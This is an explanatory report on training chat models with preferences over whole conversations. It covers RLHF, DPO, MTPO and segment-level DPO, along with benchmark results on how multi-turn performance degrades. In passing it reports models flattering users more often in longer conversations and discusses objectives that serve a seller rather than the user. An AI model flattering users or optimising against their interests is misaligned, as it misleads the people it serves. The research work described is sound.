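# Aligning chat models to whole conversations when user feedback is uncertain or changes

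## How chat models are trained on single replies, and what a session adds

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to answer messages. Aligning it means getting it to behave as its users want, within limits set by its developer. Most alignment training teaches the model to write replies that look good individually. But people use chat models in conversations, where a reply can look good on its own and turn out badly a few messages later, or the reverse.

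A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A session is a whole conversation. For example, consider a session of four turns. A user asks for a short retirement speech for a colleague, and the model writes a draft. The user says the draft is too formal, so the model makes it less formal. The user writes, "Better, thanks," and the model replies with a one-line acknowledgment. Then the user asks for a serious tone because the colleague's husband will attend. The model writes a third draft, and the user leaves without replying.

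The opening request leaves out the tone, the audience and everything about the colleague, which is normal. Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of LLM Alignment* that users find it hard to give complete and precise instructions in one message, and often work towards what they want over several. The second message is a complaint. The third is weak praise, since "better" only compares the second draft with the first. The fourth is a revision that is awkward to act on. A serious speech need not be formal, so going back to the first draft would probably be a mistake. It is also unclear whether the user's taste has changed or they have just remembered the husband. The user then sends nothing more, which is equally consistent with being happy and pasting the speech into an email, or giving up and writing it themselves.

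### Preference training, step by step

Researchers describe a chat model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. Training changes those probabilities, and the standard way to shift them towards replies people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

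The developer starts from a base model, which can only continue a text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. So the developer first trains it on example answers (roughly 10,000 around the time of InstructGPT) until it reliably replies.

To collect preferences, the developer has the model write two replies to a prompt $x$, and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better one. Judges choose between replies rather than write their own because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. The choice is only relative, so a bad reply is still recorded as the winner if the other is worse.

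A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of pairwise comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two replies have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If $y$ scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if $y$ scores two points higher, it is 88%. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change these probabilities because they depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

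The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Suppose the judge preferred a warm draft of the speech to a stiff one. If the reward model already scores the warm draft two points higher, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If it scores the warm draft two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and training changes the scores much more.

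The formula assumes that one hidden score per reply explains all the choices. No set of scores can fit the choices of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

In the last step the policy writes replies to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The developer does not simply maximise the score, however. The objective includes a penalty:

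$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so its scores become unreliable if the policy moves too far. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

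The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the stiff draft or the warm one, and the warm one scores one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the warm draft 2.7 times as often as the stiff one. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the warm draft about 22,000 times as often. When $\beta$ is small, small errors in the reward model can therefore greatly change how often the policy writes each draft.

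Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this formula to express a reply's score as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt. Substituting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the developer train the policy directly on the judge's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

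Developers still use methods of this family, often in combination. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a set of small open models, describes a final alignment stage that uses an online version of DPO, in which a reward model scores fresh replies. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on another set of small models, describes building preference data from about a million conversations. For each conversation, the developers sampled five replies from their model and had a jury of language models score every candidate. The highest scorer became the winner and the lowest the loser. Filtering left preference data for about 700,000 conversations.

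After a model has learned to predict text, a growing share of the computing goes into reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, alongside preference training. A program can't check a retirement speech that way, so training for this kind of work still depends on someone's preference.

### What the judge does not see

The prompt $x$ can be a single message or a whole conversation up to the point where the model must reply. According to Lambert, developers normally collect preferences only between replies to the last prompt of a conversation. Sometimes they collect them at every turn and continue the conversation from the preferred reply. For training, they commonly unroll a long conversation into separate examples, one per reply.

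The speech session could therefore become four training examples, and in the fourth the model would see everything the user had written, including the mention of the husband. But each training episode is just one prompt and one reply, and the reply has no influence on which prompt comes next. In reinforcement learning terms, the horizon, which is the number of turns the objective counts, is one. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating users, likewise describes RLHF's optimisation as generally limited to single-turn responses. This report uses the term "single-reply training" for training in which the judge assesses each reply without seeing what the user says next.

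In the first turn, the model could have asked how formal the speech should be and who would be in the room instead of writing a draft. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly tell whether a direct answer or a clarifying question is better without seeing how the user reacts and how the model uses that reaction. The question might have brought up the husband at the start and made two drafts unnecessary, or it might have annoyed a user who had no idea what tone they wanted until they saw a stiff draft. A rater who sees only the first reply has to guess, and the reward model is trained on that guess.

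In a real session, the reply also affects what comes after it. The user complained about the stiff draft, but might have responded to a warmer one with thanks or a request to tone it down. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to distinguish two kinds of test that are both called "multi-turn". In a static test, the transcript is fixed in advance regardless of how the model replies, while in an interactive test, the next message depends on the reply.

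A session also contains evidence about what the user wants, but single-reply training uses it oddly. In the unrolled data, the user's complaint "too formal" is part of the prompt for the second draft. It doesn't count against the first draft, which another person or a language model has judged separately, even though the user's opinion of that draft is the one that matters. There may be a good reason for this. Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since that could encourage sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests).

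Some researchers have started to have the judge compare longer pieces of conversation. *DynSess* (2026), a paper on role-playing chatbots, argues that a preference between two single replies doesn't capture behaviour over a long stretch, so it uses preferences between segments of several turns instead.

### Session alignment, conversational skill and personalisation

"Getting better at long conversations" can mean at least three different things, and papers and product announcements easily run them together.

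Aligning a model to a session means choosing replies so that the conversation as a whole serves the user. This is different from conversational skill, which includes keeping track of what the user said, following instructions from earlier turns, and identifying what "it" refers to. Models have struggled with these skills. Chang and colleagues list failures that include forgetting information, linking to the wrong earlier content, and misunderstandings that accumulate over turns.

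*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests how earlier turns affect a chat model's skill. It takes instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard single-prompt test, and places up to seven related requests, with replies by another model, before each one. The final instruction makes sense without them. A judge model then compares the chat model's reply at the end of the conversation with its reply to the instruction alone. A win rate of 50% for the reply in conversation means that the extra turns did no harm. GPT-5 Chat won only 40.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 47.6%, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B reached 53.2%. GPT-5 Chat had the highest score of the ten models on AlpacaEval itself, so an ordinary leaderboard would hide its loss in conversation. These models are no longer the newest, so the method may be more useful than the ranking.

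Training can also reduce the loss. When Graf and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic conversations to the supervised training of the open model Olmo 3 7B, its win rate against itself rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its scores for following precise instructions and on a test of general knowledge each fell by about five points. Adding the conversations at the preference stage gave a smaller gain, from 35.0% to 41.2%, and left both scores almost unchanged.

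But a perfect score on this test would be weak evidence that a model could handle the retirement speech. The earlier turns are fixed, and another model wrote the replies in them. No user reacts to the final answer, so the test cannot reward a clarifying question for the useful information the user would have given in response. *Model vs. User* (2026) finds a related gap in multi-turn evaluations. They have checked whether a model's abilities or assigned persona stay the same as the conversation goes on, but not how the model's orientation shifts.

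Session alignment requires skill, but skill is not enough. A model that has lost track of the user's comment "too formal" by the fourth turn will probably write a stiff third draft, whatever its training objective. Another model could recall every word of the session and still handle it badly, for instance by praising each of its own drafts until the user stopped objecting.

Personalisation, the last of the three, carries information about one user across many sessions. It needs memory, which Li and colleagues define broadly as any mechanism that preserves or reconstructs relevant information beyond what the model is currently working with, such as summaries or an external store. Suppose the system files the note "dislikes formal writing" after the speech session. A month later the same user wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the note makes the letter worse because the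 complaint was only about that speech. A model can serve a new user well over a session without any stored notes, and having many notes doesn't guarantee that it will.

This leaves the developer of a chat model with three questions, all of which arise in the speech example. The first is whether training should optimise the score of each draft or the value of the whole conversation. The second is what can be learned about the drafts from a complaint, from "better, thanks", or from a user who leaves without replying. The third is what the model should do when it does not know what the user wants, or when what the user wants is changing, possibly because of something the model wrote.

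## Why the best reply at each turn need not make the best conversation

To decide whether training should score each draft or the whole conversation, a developer first needs a definition of what a whole conversation is worth. Shani and colleagues describe a conversation as a finite-horizon contextual Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning for choices that affect later choices. It has these parts:

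- The context $c$ is the opening prompt.
- The state $x_h$ is the dialogue so far, up to the point where the model must write its $h$-th reply.
- The action $y_h$ is that reply, taken as a whole.
- The transition $p(x_{h+1}\mid c, x_h, y_h)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The next state is the old dialogue plus the reply and the user's next message, so the transition amounts to a prediction of what the user will write.
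- The horizon $H$ is the number of replies before the conversation ends.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Conversations satisfy this trivially, because the state contains everything written so far.

Now let $U$ be a score for finished conversations. The session objective is to find the policy with the highest expected score at the end:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\big[\,U(c, x_{H+1})\,\big]$$

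The expectation averages over the model's random choices and users' possible replies. Shani and colleagues compare pairs of finished conversations instead of scoring each one, but this affects only how to train a model, not the argument here.

Single-reply training is the same problem with $H=1$, so nothing after the reply counts.

The state doesn't include what the user privately wants. Someone who wants a light retirement speech and someone who wants a solemn one can send the same first message, so the model can't tell them apart. The value of a reply is therefore an average over both users. A reply can also reveal which one is writing, by getting the user to write something only one of them would.

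### The argument, with numbers

The case against judging replies one at a time goes like this:

1. How much a reply helps the session depends on what the user and the model write after it.
2. A judge who sees only the reply has to guess at this.
3. Training makes the replies that judges score highly more probable, whether or not the guesses were right.

Training can therefore make sessions worse while making replies look better, but only if judges' guesses are wrong in a consistent direction. If some judges overrate clarifying questions and others underrate them by the same amount, the errors roughly cancel out in the reward model. But if most judges underrate them, the reward model learns to do the same, and collecting more judgements only makes it match their mistake more precisely.

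Suppose half the people who ask for a retirement speech want a light one and half want a solemn one. The model can write a light draft at once or ask which kind the user wants. A session is worth 1 if it starts with the right draft and 0.6 if it starts with the wrong one, because the user then has to explain the problem and wait for another. Writing the light draft at once is therefore worth 0.8 on average. Asking is worth 0.9, because it takes the user a little effort but leads to the right draft either way. A judge who sees only the first reply may still prefer the light draft, because it is a finished speech and the question is not.

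| First reply | Judge's score | Session if the user wants a light speech | Session if the user wants a solemn speech | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a light draft | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ask which they want | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the starting model drafts half the time and asks the other half, its average session value is 0.85 and its average judge score is 0.50. Suppose we then train it on the judge's scores, with a penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$ for moving away from the starting model. The best policy drafts about 55 times as often as it asks, which raises the average judge score to 0.69 but lowers the average session value to 0.80. A developer who watched only the judge's scores would think the training had worked. With session values as the training scores instead, the best policy would ask 2.7 times as often as it drafts, and the average session value would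 rise to 0.87.

These numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the result, so the session objective doesn't favour questions in general. For example, if the user could fix a wrong draft with one short message, leaving the session worth 0.9, drafting at once would average 0.95 and asking would waste time.

The argument also applies to replies that aren't questions. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks bad by itself but may be part of a good strategy for getting a better price. A longer horizon helps the user only if $U$ measures what is good for the user, and in this example it measures what is good for the seller.

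### A judge who could look ahead

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Someone who has used chat models a lot has a fair idea of what happens after a vague request gets a generic draft. Suppose a judge had perfect foresight and scored each reply by the expected value of the finished conversation:

$$Q^{\pi}(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\big[\,U(c,x_{H+1})\mid x_h,y_h\,\big]$$

This judge would give the draft 0.8 and the question 0.9, so training on its scores would favour the question. In general, a model follows the best policy for the whole session if it always picks the reply with the highest expected final value, calculated on the assumption that it will also choose well later. A developer can therefore train on one reply at a time without loss, provided the score reflects the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Some training methods try to estimate such scores.

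$Q$ depends on the model as well as the user, hence the superscript $\pi$. Suppose the model asks its question, gets an answer, and then half the time ignores the answer and guesses. When it guesses, the session is worth 0.7 on average, because the user has answered a question that didn't help. Asking is then worth 0.8 overall, no better than drafting at once. A rater who marks down clarifying questions may be right about this model but wrong about one that uses the answers.

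The distinction between a good next message and a good conversation is older than today's chat models. *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Lee and Cho, 2019) separated utterance-level inference, which searches for the likeliest next utterance, from conversation-level inference, which searches for the utterance that leads to the likeliest conversation. The system kept ten candidate utterances and continued the conversation from each, using the same neural network to generate the other speaker's replies. Looking four steps ahead changed the system's choice 42% of the time. It also raised people's ratings from 1.67 to 1.98 on a scale from 0 to 3, although each rating had a standard deviation of almost 0.2. The system searched for likely conversations, which aren't necessarily good ones, so the paper is more a precedent for the argument than evidence for it.

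### Does skill at single replies carry over?

A defender of single-reply training could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters much in practice, because a model that writes better single replies presumably understands language and tasks better, which should also help it in conversations.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models retain this skill when the user supplies the details gradually. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling other software, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour,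 that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours, but the right answer is five.

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers didn't tell the tested models that more information was coming. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations including the controls. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. When the models received the same pieces together as a bulleted list, they scored 95% as high as with the whole instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

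Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into two parts. A model's aptitude on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, which is roughly its best case. Its unreliability is the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same model and instruction, good and bad runs ended about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

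Early answers seem to cause much of the problem. The models often proposed complete solutions before they had the necessary facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on those solutions after new information had made them wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, unreliability stayed at around 30 points even when the randomness setting was zero for both the model and the simulated user.

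Translation was an exception. When the user sent a German document two sentences at a time, the same two models translated it about as well as when they received it whole. New sentences don't change the correct translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the answer to the whole problem. This suggests that extra turns mainly hurt performance when later information forces the model to revise earlier work.

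Much of the models' skill with whole instructions carried over to split ones. Averaged across the six tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 76 with whole instructions and 49 with split ones, while the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 43 and 25. GPT-4.1 still scored about twice as high as Llama with split instructions. But it lost a similar proportion of its score, and with split instructions it did only slightly better than Llama did with whole ones.

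*TurnWise* compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same instruction alone. Graf and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, Olmo, Qwen and Llama. In every family, the larger model did better in conversation when its replies were compared with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers. Qwen 3 32B won 67.7% of these comparisons and Qwen 3 8B won 48.9%. When each model was compared with its own single replies, however, the larger model in each family did worse than the smaller one, with 48.5% for Qwen 3 32B and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B. This may be partly because a strong model's single replies are harder to beat. Most of the models did worse in conversation than alone even though the final instruction was complete, so missing information can't fully explain weak performance in conversation.

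### Retests on newer models

Newer models seem to be better at this, but it is unclear by how much. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. However, the article describes the baseline as the bulleted list, while the 39% came from a comparison with the original instruction. Measured against the list, the 2025 loss would have been about 36% rather than 39%, so the improvement may be only half as large as it appears.

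Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the six tasks on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when instructions arrived in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with whole instructions but not the smallest loss. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the 2025 study, so differences in the set-up probably explain much of the change between the studies. Comparing models within the rerun is safer, and there GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was nearly a third smaller than GPT-4o's.

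The loss also appears outside these six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) finds it on questions that require a model to combine several facts, both with and without a search system to look them up. The search method that did best on whole questions lost the most in absolute terms when the questions arrived in pieces.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions from real patients instead of a simulated user. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But a follow-up is a different question and may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same task.

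### How an early reply affects later ones

The first premise was that a reply's value depends on what comes after it. Li, Li and colleagues tested one way this can happen. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average score across all tasks rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 because the effect varied so much. Scores for calling other software rose by 22 points, while scores for Python code fell by 13, presumably because the earlier drafts contained useful work.

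The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than it did with the whole instruction. In 151 of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each conversation had about six replies to try and repeated runs didn't always give the same result. Still, the two experiments together are good evidence that an early reply can damage a conversation through its effect on the model, even if the user's later messages stay the same. Anyone judging an early reply would therefore have to predict its effect on the model as well as on the user.

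### Capability and alignment

None of these studies shows that single-reply training caused the loss. To show that, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, changing only how many future turns the objective counts. A model could answer early because its judges preferred finished drafts to questions, or because it was trained mostly on complete instructions, where answering at once is right.

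There is some evidence for this second explanation. When Graf and colleagues added synthetic conversations to preference training, their model's replies in conversation improved, even though the training still compared only final replies and so had a horizon of one. Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, labelled each of the user's messages before the last reply with an estimate of how relevant it was to the task. Scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, without any retraining. When Laban and Hayashi added a final message that repeated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, though it had scored 93 with whole instructions. At least part of the loss therefore comes from how models use what is already in the conversation.

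The split-instruction test is also a poor measure of how well a session serves the user. The simulated user's goal is fixed, and the missing facts arrive whether or not the model asks for them, so a clarifying question can change their order but gains little else. A wrong early answer may mislead the model later, but the conversation continues until the model gets the answer right or the facts run out. The test doesn't subtract anything for the user's wasted time, so a model could get a perfect score while being exhausting to work with. In the retirement speech example, this would mean ignoring the user's effort in reading and correcting a bad draft.

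Laban and Hayashi think their test probably underestimates the problem, since real users get frustrated, give up, or never supply all the information. That seems plausible, but real users can also help a conversation recover in ways the simulated user couldn't, for example by pointing out which assumption was wrong.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) comes closer to testing alignment because it checks replies for undesirable behaviour, such as flattery, instead of correct answers. It tests 15 models on opening messages and on continuing real conversations. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. This gives some support to the idea that good behaviour in single replies carries over. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place on opening messages to 11th and 14th in longer conversations, largely because they failed the checks for flattery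 and deliberately human-like speech far more often. Even Grok 4.7, which had the lowest rate of violations, failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. However, each check in a conversation covers several replies, which gives a model more chances to fail. The users' messages come from existing conversations, so a flattering reply can't change what the user writes next or how the conversation ends.

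## Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

A conversation-level preference is a judgement that one complete conversation is better than another. In the retirement speech example, a judge might compare two sessions that begin with the same request. In the first, the model writes three drafts and the user leaves without replying. In the second, the model asks who will be in the room and then writes one draft, which the user accepts. The judge picks the second session and doesn't have to rate the model's question separately.

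Shani and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), a training method that uses verdicts like this. It treats a conversation as the decision process described in the previous section. Its data are pairs of final states, which are finished conversations with the same opening prompt. A preference model learns from these pairs to predict $\mathcal{P}(x_{H+1} \succ x'_{H+1})$, the probability that a judge prefers the first conversation to the second.

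### A policy that no other policy beats

One approach is to fit a Bradley-Terry score to finished conversations and train the policy to raise it. Shani and colleagues also tested this method, under the name multi-turn RLHF. But scores can't represent cyclic preferences, whether over whole conversations or single replies. Suppose a model can draft the speech at once, ask a question first, or offer three short samples. Judges prefer asking to drafting, samples to asking, and drafting to samples, each 70% of the time. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the best-fitting scores are all the same, so they wrongly predict an even split in every comparison. And if the model always uses one of these approaches, judges will prefer another one 70% of the time.

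MTPO drops the score and looks for this policy instead:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For each policy $\pi$, the inner part finds the opponent $\pi'$ that does best against it. The outer part picks the policy with the best worst-case result. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Both players face the same judge, so they end up with the same policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the example, this policy would use each habit a third of the time. Against a model that always drafts, it would win 50%, 70% and 30% of comparisons with its three habits, an average of 50%.

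This objective counts how often a session is preferred and ignores the size of the difference in value, which can matter. In the previous section's invented example, asking a question led to a session worth 0.9, while drafting at once led to one worth 1 or 0.6, depending on which speech the user wanted. A judge who always picks the more valuable session would prefer each approach half the time. MTPO would score them as tied, although asking is worth more on average. If judges are less consistent when two sessions are close in value, asking would win more than half the comparisons, so the objective would partly reflect its higher average value.

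### From one verdict to a value for each reply

The model still has to write one reply at a time, so MTPO needs to know how each reply affects the final verdict. It uses a preference-based Q-function:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{P}(z\succ z')\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is the finished conversation if the model sends $y$ after the dialogue $x$ and then follows $\pi$, and $z'$ is a conversation produced by the comparison policy $\pi'$. So $Q$ is the probability that $z$ is preferred to $z'$. The full version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model at this turn and later ones.

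The policy $\pi$ continues from the current point, but $\pi'$ starts again from the first turn, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. Suppose the model has written a stiff draft and the user has complained. The best recovery might still lose to a conversation in which the model asked a question first. Training would miss that comparison if both policies started from the complaint. MTPO is designed to find a policy that no other policy beats, including those that would never have caused the complaint. Shani and colleagues prove that improving individual replies by this measure still improves the policy as a whole.

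During training, the policy's opponent is itself. Each round changes its probabilities as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\,\eta Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(x,y)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ is again the penalty weight. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the starting model and the current one, and the third raises the probability of replies that tend to win. If two replies were equally likely before and lead to wins 60% and 40% of the time, a step of $\eta=1$ makes the first 1.22 times as likely as the second. The next round uses the improved policy as the opponent.

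This process provably converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the value of every state is known exactly. Language models have too many states to calculate each value, so a second neural network estimates the values and the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Shani and colleagues also tried a variant that generates conversations with a blend of the current policy and the starting model. It did somewhat better, perhaps because more varied conversations make the comparisons more informative.

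### Teaching students and selling cars

The main experiment, Education Dialogue, has a teacher explain a topic to a student without knowing whether the student prefers lectures, discussion or hands-on work. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations, and the researchers used them to train small T5 language models to play both parts. Gemini then picked the better conversation in each pair, based on a description of good teaching, and the researchers trained the teacher on these choices.

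They also trained teachers on judgements of single replies, in two ways. In the first, the AI judge compared two replies by their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. In the second, they continued the lesson from both replies and had the judge compare the results. The table gives win rates with Gemini as the judge, over 1,000 conversations per comparison. The MTPO results are for the blended variant, and the single-reply results are for the first method.

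| Comparison | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO against the starting model | 91% | 96% |
| MTPO against single-reply RLHF | 72% | about 94% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-reply RLHF | 55% | 82% |

The last row is the most direct test of judging whole conversations, because both of its methods learn a Bradley-Terry score. Judging whole conversations gives a small advantage with the smaller teacher and a large one with the bigger teacher. Most of MTPO's lead with the smaller teacher therefore seems to come from not learning such a score.

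In a second set of comparisons, judged by a smaller AI model, single-reply RLHF beat the starting model 84% of the time and multi-turn RLHF beat it 79% of the time. But multi-turn RLHF won 60% of direct comparisons between the two, so a method's win rate against the starting model can be misleading on its own.

Standard MTPO also won 60% of its comparisons with RLHF trained on the second kind of single-reply judgement, where the judge did see how each lesson ended. Shani and colleagues suggest that these judgements go out of date because they reflect how lessons end under the policy that generated them, and training changes that policy.

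The other experiment, Car Dealer, has a known objective, the sale price. The researchers turned price differences into preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. Trained on a fixed set of these preferences, MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning, trained directly on the prices, reached 58.4. MTPO's lead over RLHF is surprising because the preferences fitted RLHF's assumption exactly. Shani and colleagues tentatively suggest that MTPO did better because a preference model generalises better than a reward model.

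Both experiments are proofs of concept. The models were small even by 2024 standards, a language model played the student or customer, and no person judged the lessons. Shani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the goal of Education Dialogue as matching Gemini's preferences rather than a human rater's.

### One verdict for many turns

The main objection to conversation-level preferences is that one verdict gives very little information about which turn mattered. Working this out is called credit assignment. If a judge rejects the retirement speech session with three drafts, the problem might be the stiff first draft, the awkward third one, or neither. The model's polite acknowledgement after the second draft was fine, but it is also part of the rejected conversation.

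Averaging can solve the problem, but it takes many conversations. Suppose a reply improves a conversation by one point, while everything else, including what the user writes, typically moves the score by three points in either direction. To detect the improvement at two standard errors, a developer would need about 72 conversations with the reply and 72 without it. If everything else typically moved the score by only one point, eight of each would be enough.

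Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO: Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization for Social Agents*, raise this objection in two forms against methods that apply DPO directly to pairs of whole conversations. Such methods train the model away from every reply in the losing conversation, including the good ones. A conversation can also win because the other speaker was more cooperative, and then the model learns to copy replies that didn't help. MTPO is less exposed to both problems because its value network estimates how each reply changes the chance of winning, but the network has to learn that from the same noisy verdicts.

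### Training on the turns that made the difference

Ma and colleagues' answer, segment-level DPO, compares short stretches of two conversations. They developed it on SOTOPIA, a role-playing test in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. GPT-4o scores how far a character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the conversation affects the relationship, from −5 to 5. The method builds its training pairs in four steps:

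1. It takes a conversation in which the model's character scored below 7 for its goal, and GPT-4o picks the turn where the model went wrong.
2. The model restarts from just before that turn and produces five new conversations.
3. The best of the five becomes the winner if it improves on the original. Otherwise, the method discards the example.
4. GPT-4o selects the stretch of the winner that made it better, and the method takes a stretch of the same length from the loser.

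The loss is the DPO loss with the reply scores added up over the stretch:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=e}^{e+k}\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y^w_t\mid x^w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_t\mid x^w_t)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^l_t\mid x^l_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_t\mid x^l_t)}\Big]\Big)$$

The sum starts at the faulty turn $e$, and $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and loser. Ma and colleagues' derivation has the same unknown constant for every turn, instead of the prompt term that cancels in ordinary DPO. The winner and loser must have the same number of turns for these constants to cancel.

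The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4-turbo, then trained it on 1,019 such pairs. When the model talked to a copy of itself, its average goal score was 7.81 before preference training, 7.95 after DPO on single turns, 8.29 after the better of two whole-conversation methods, and 8.56 after segment-level DPO. With GPT-4o as the other speaker, segment-level DPO's lead over whole-conversation training shrank to 0.11 points. These figures come from a single test run.

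Restarting at the error doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the researchers restarted there but trained on everything that followed, the score was 8.19, slightly below the score for training on whole conversations from scratch. Cutting both sides to three turns raised it to 8.40. The cut may have helped by removing irrelevant turns or by making the lengths equal. Matching lengths mattered, since training broke down in two of the tests with unequal stretches.

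GPT-4o also has to find the faulty turn. Three of the paper's authors checked its choice in 40 examples and, on average, rated it correct in 68%, ambiguous in 27% and wrong in 5%. The faulty turn may be harder to find in an ordinary chat, where the user's goal isn't written down. SOTOPIA also rewards the model for achieving its own character's goal, so a higher score is evidence of better planning and social skill rather than of better service to a user.

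### Dividing the outcome among the turns

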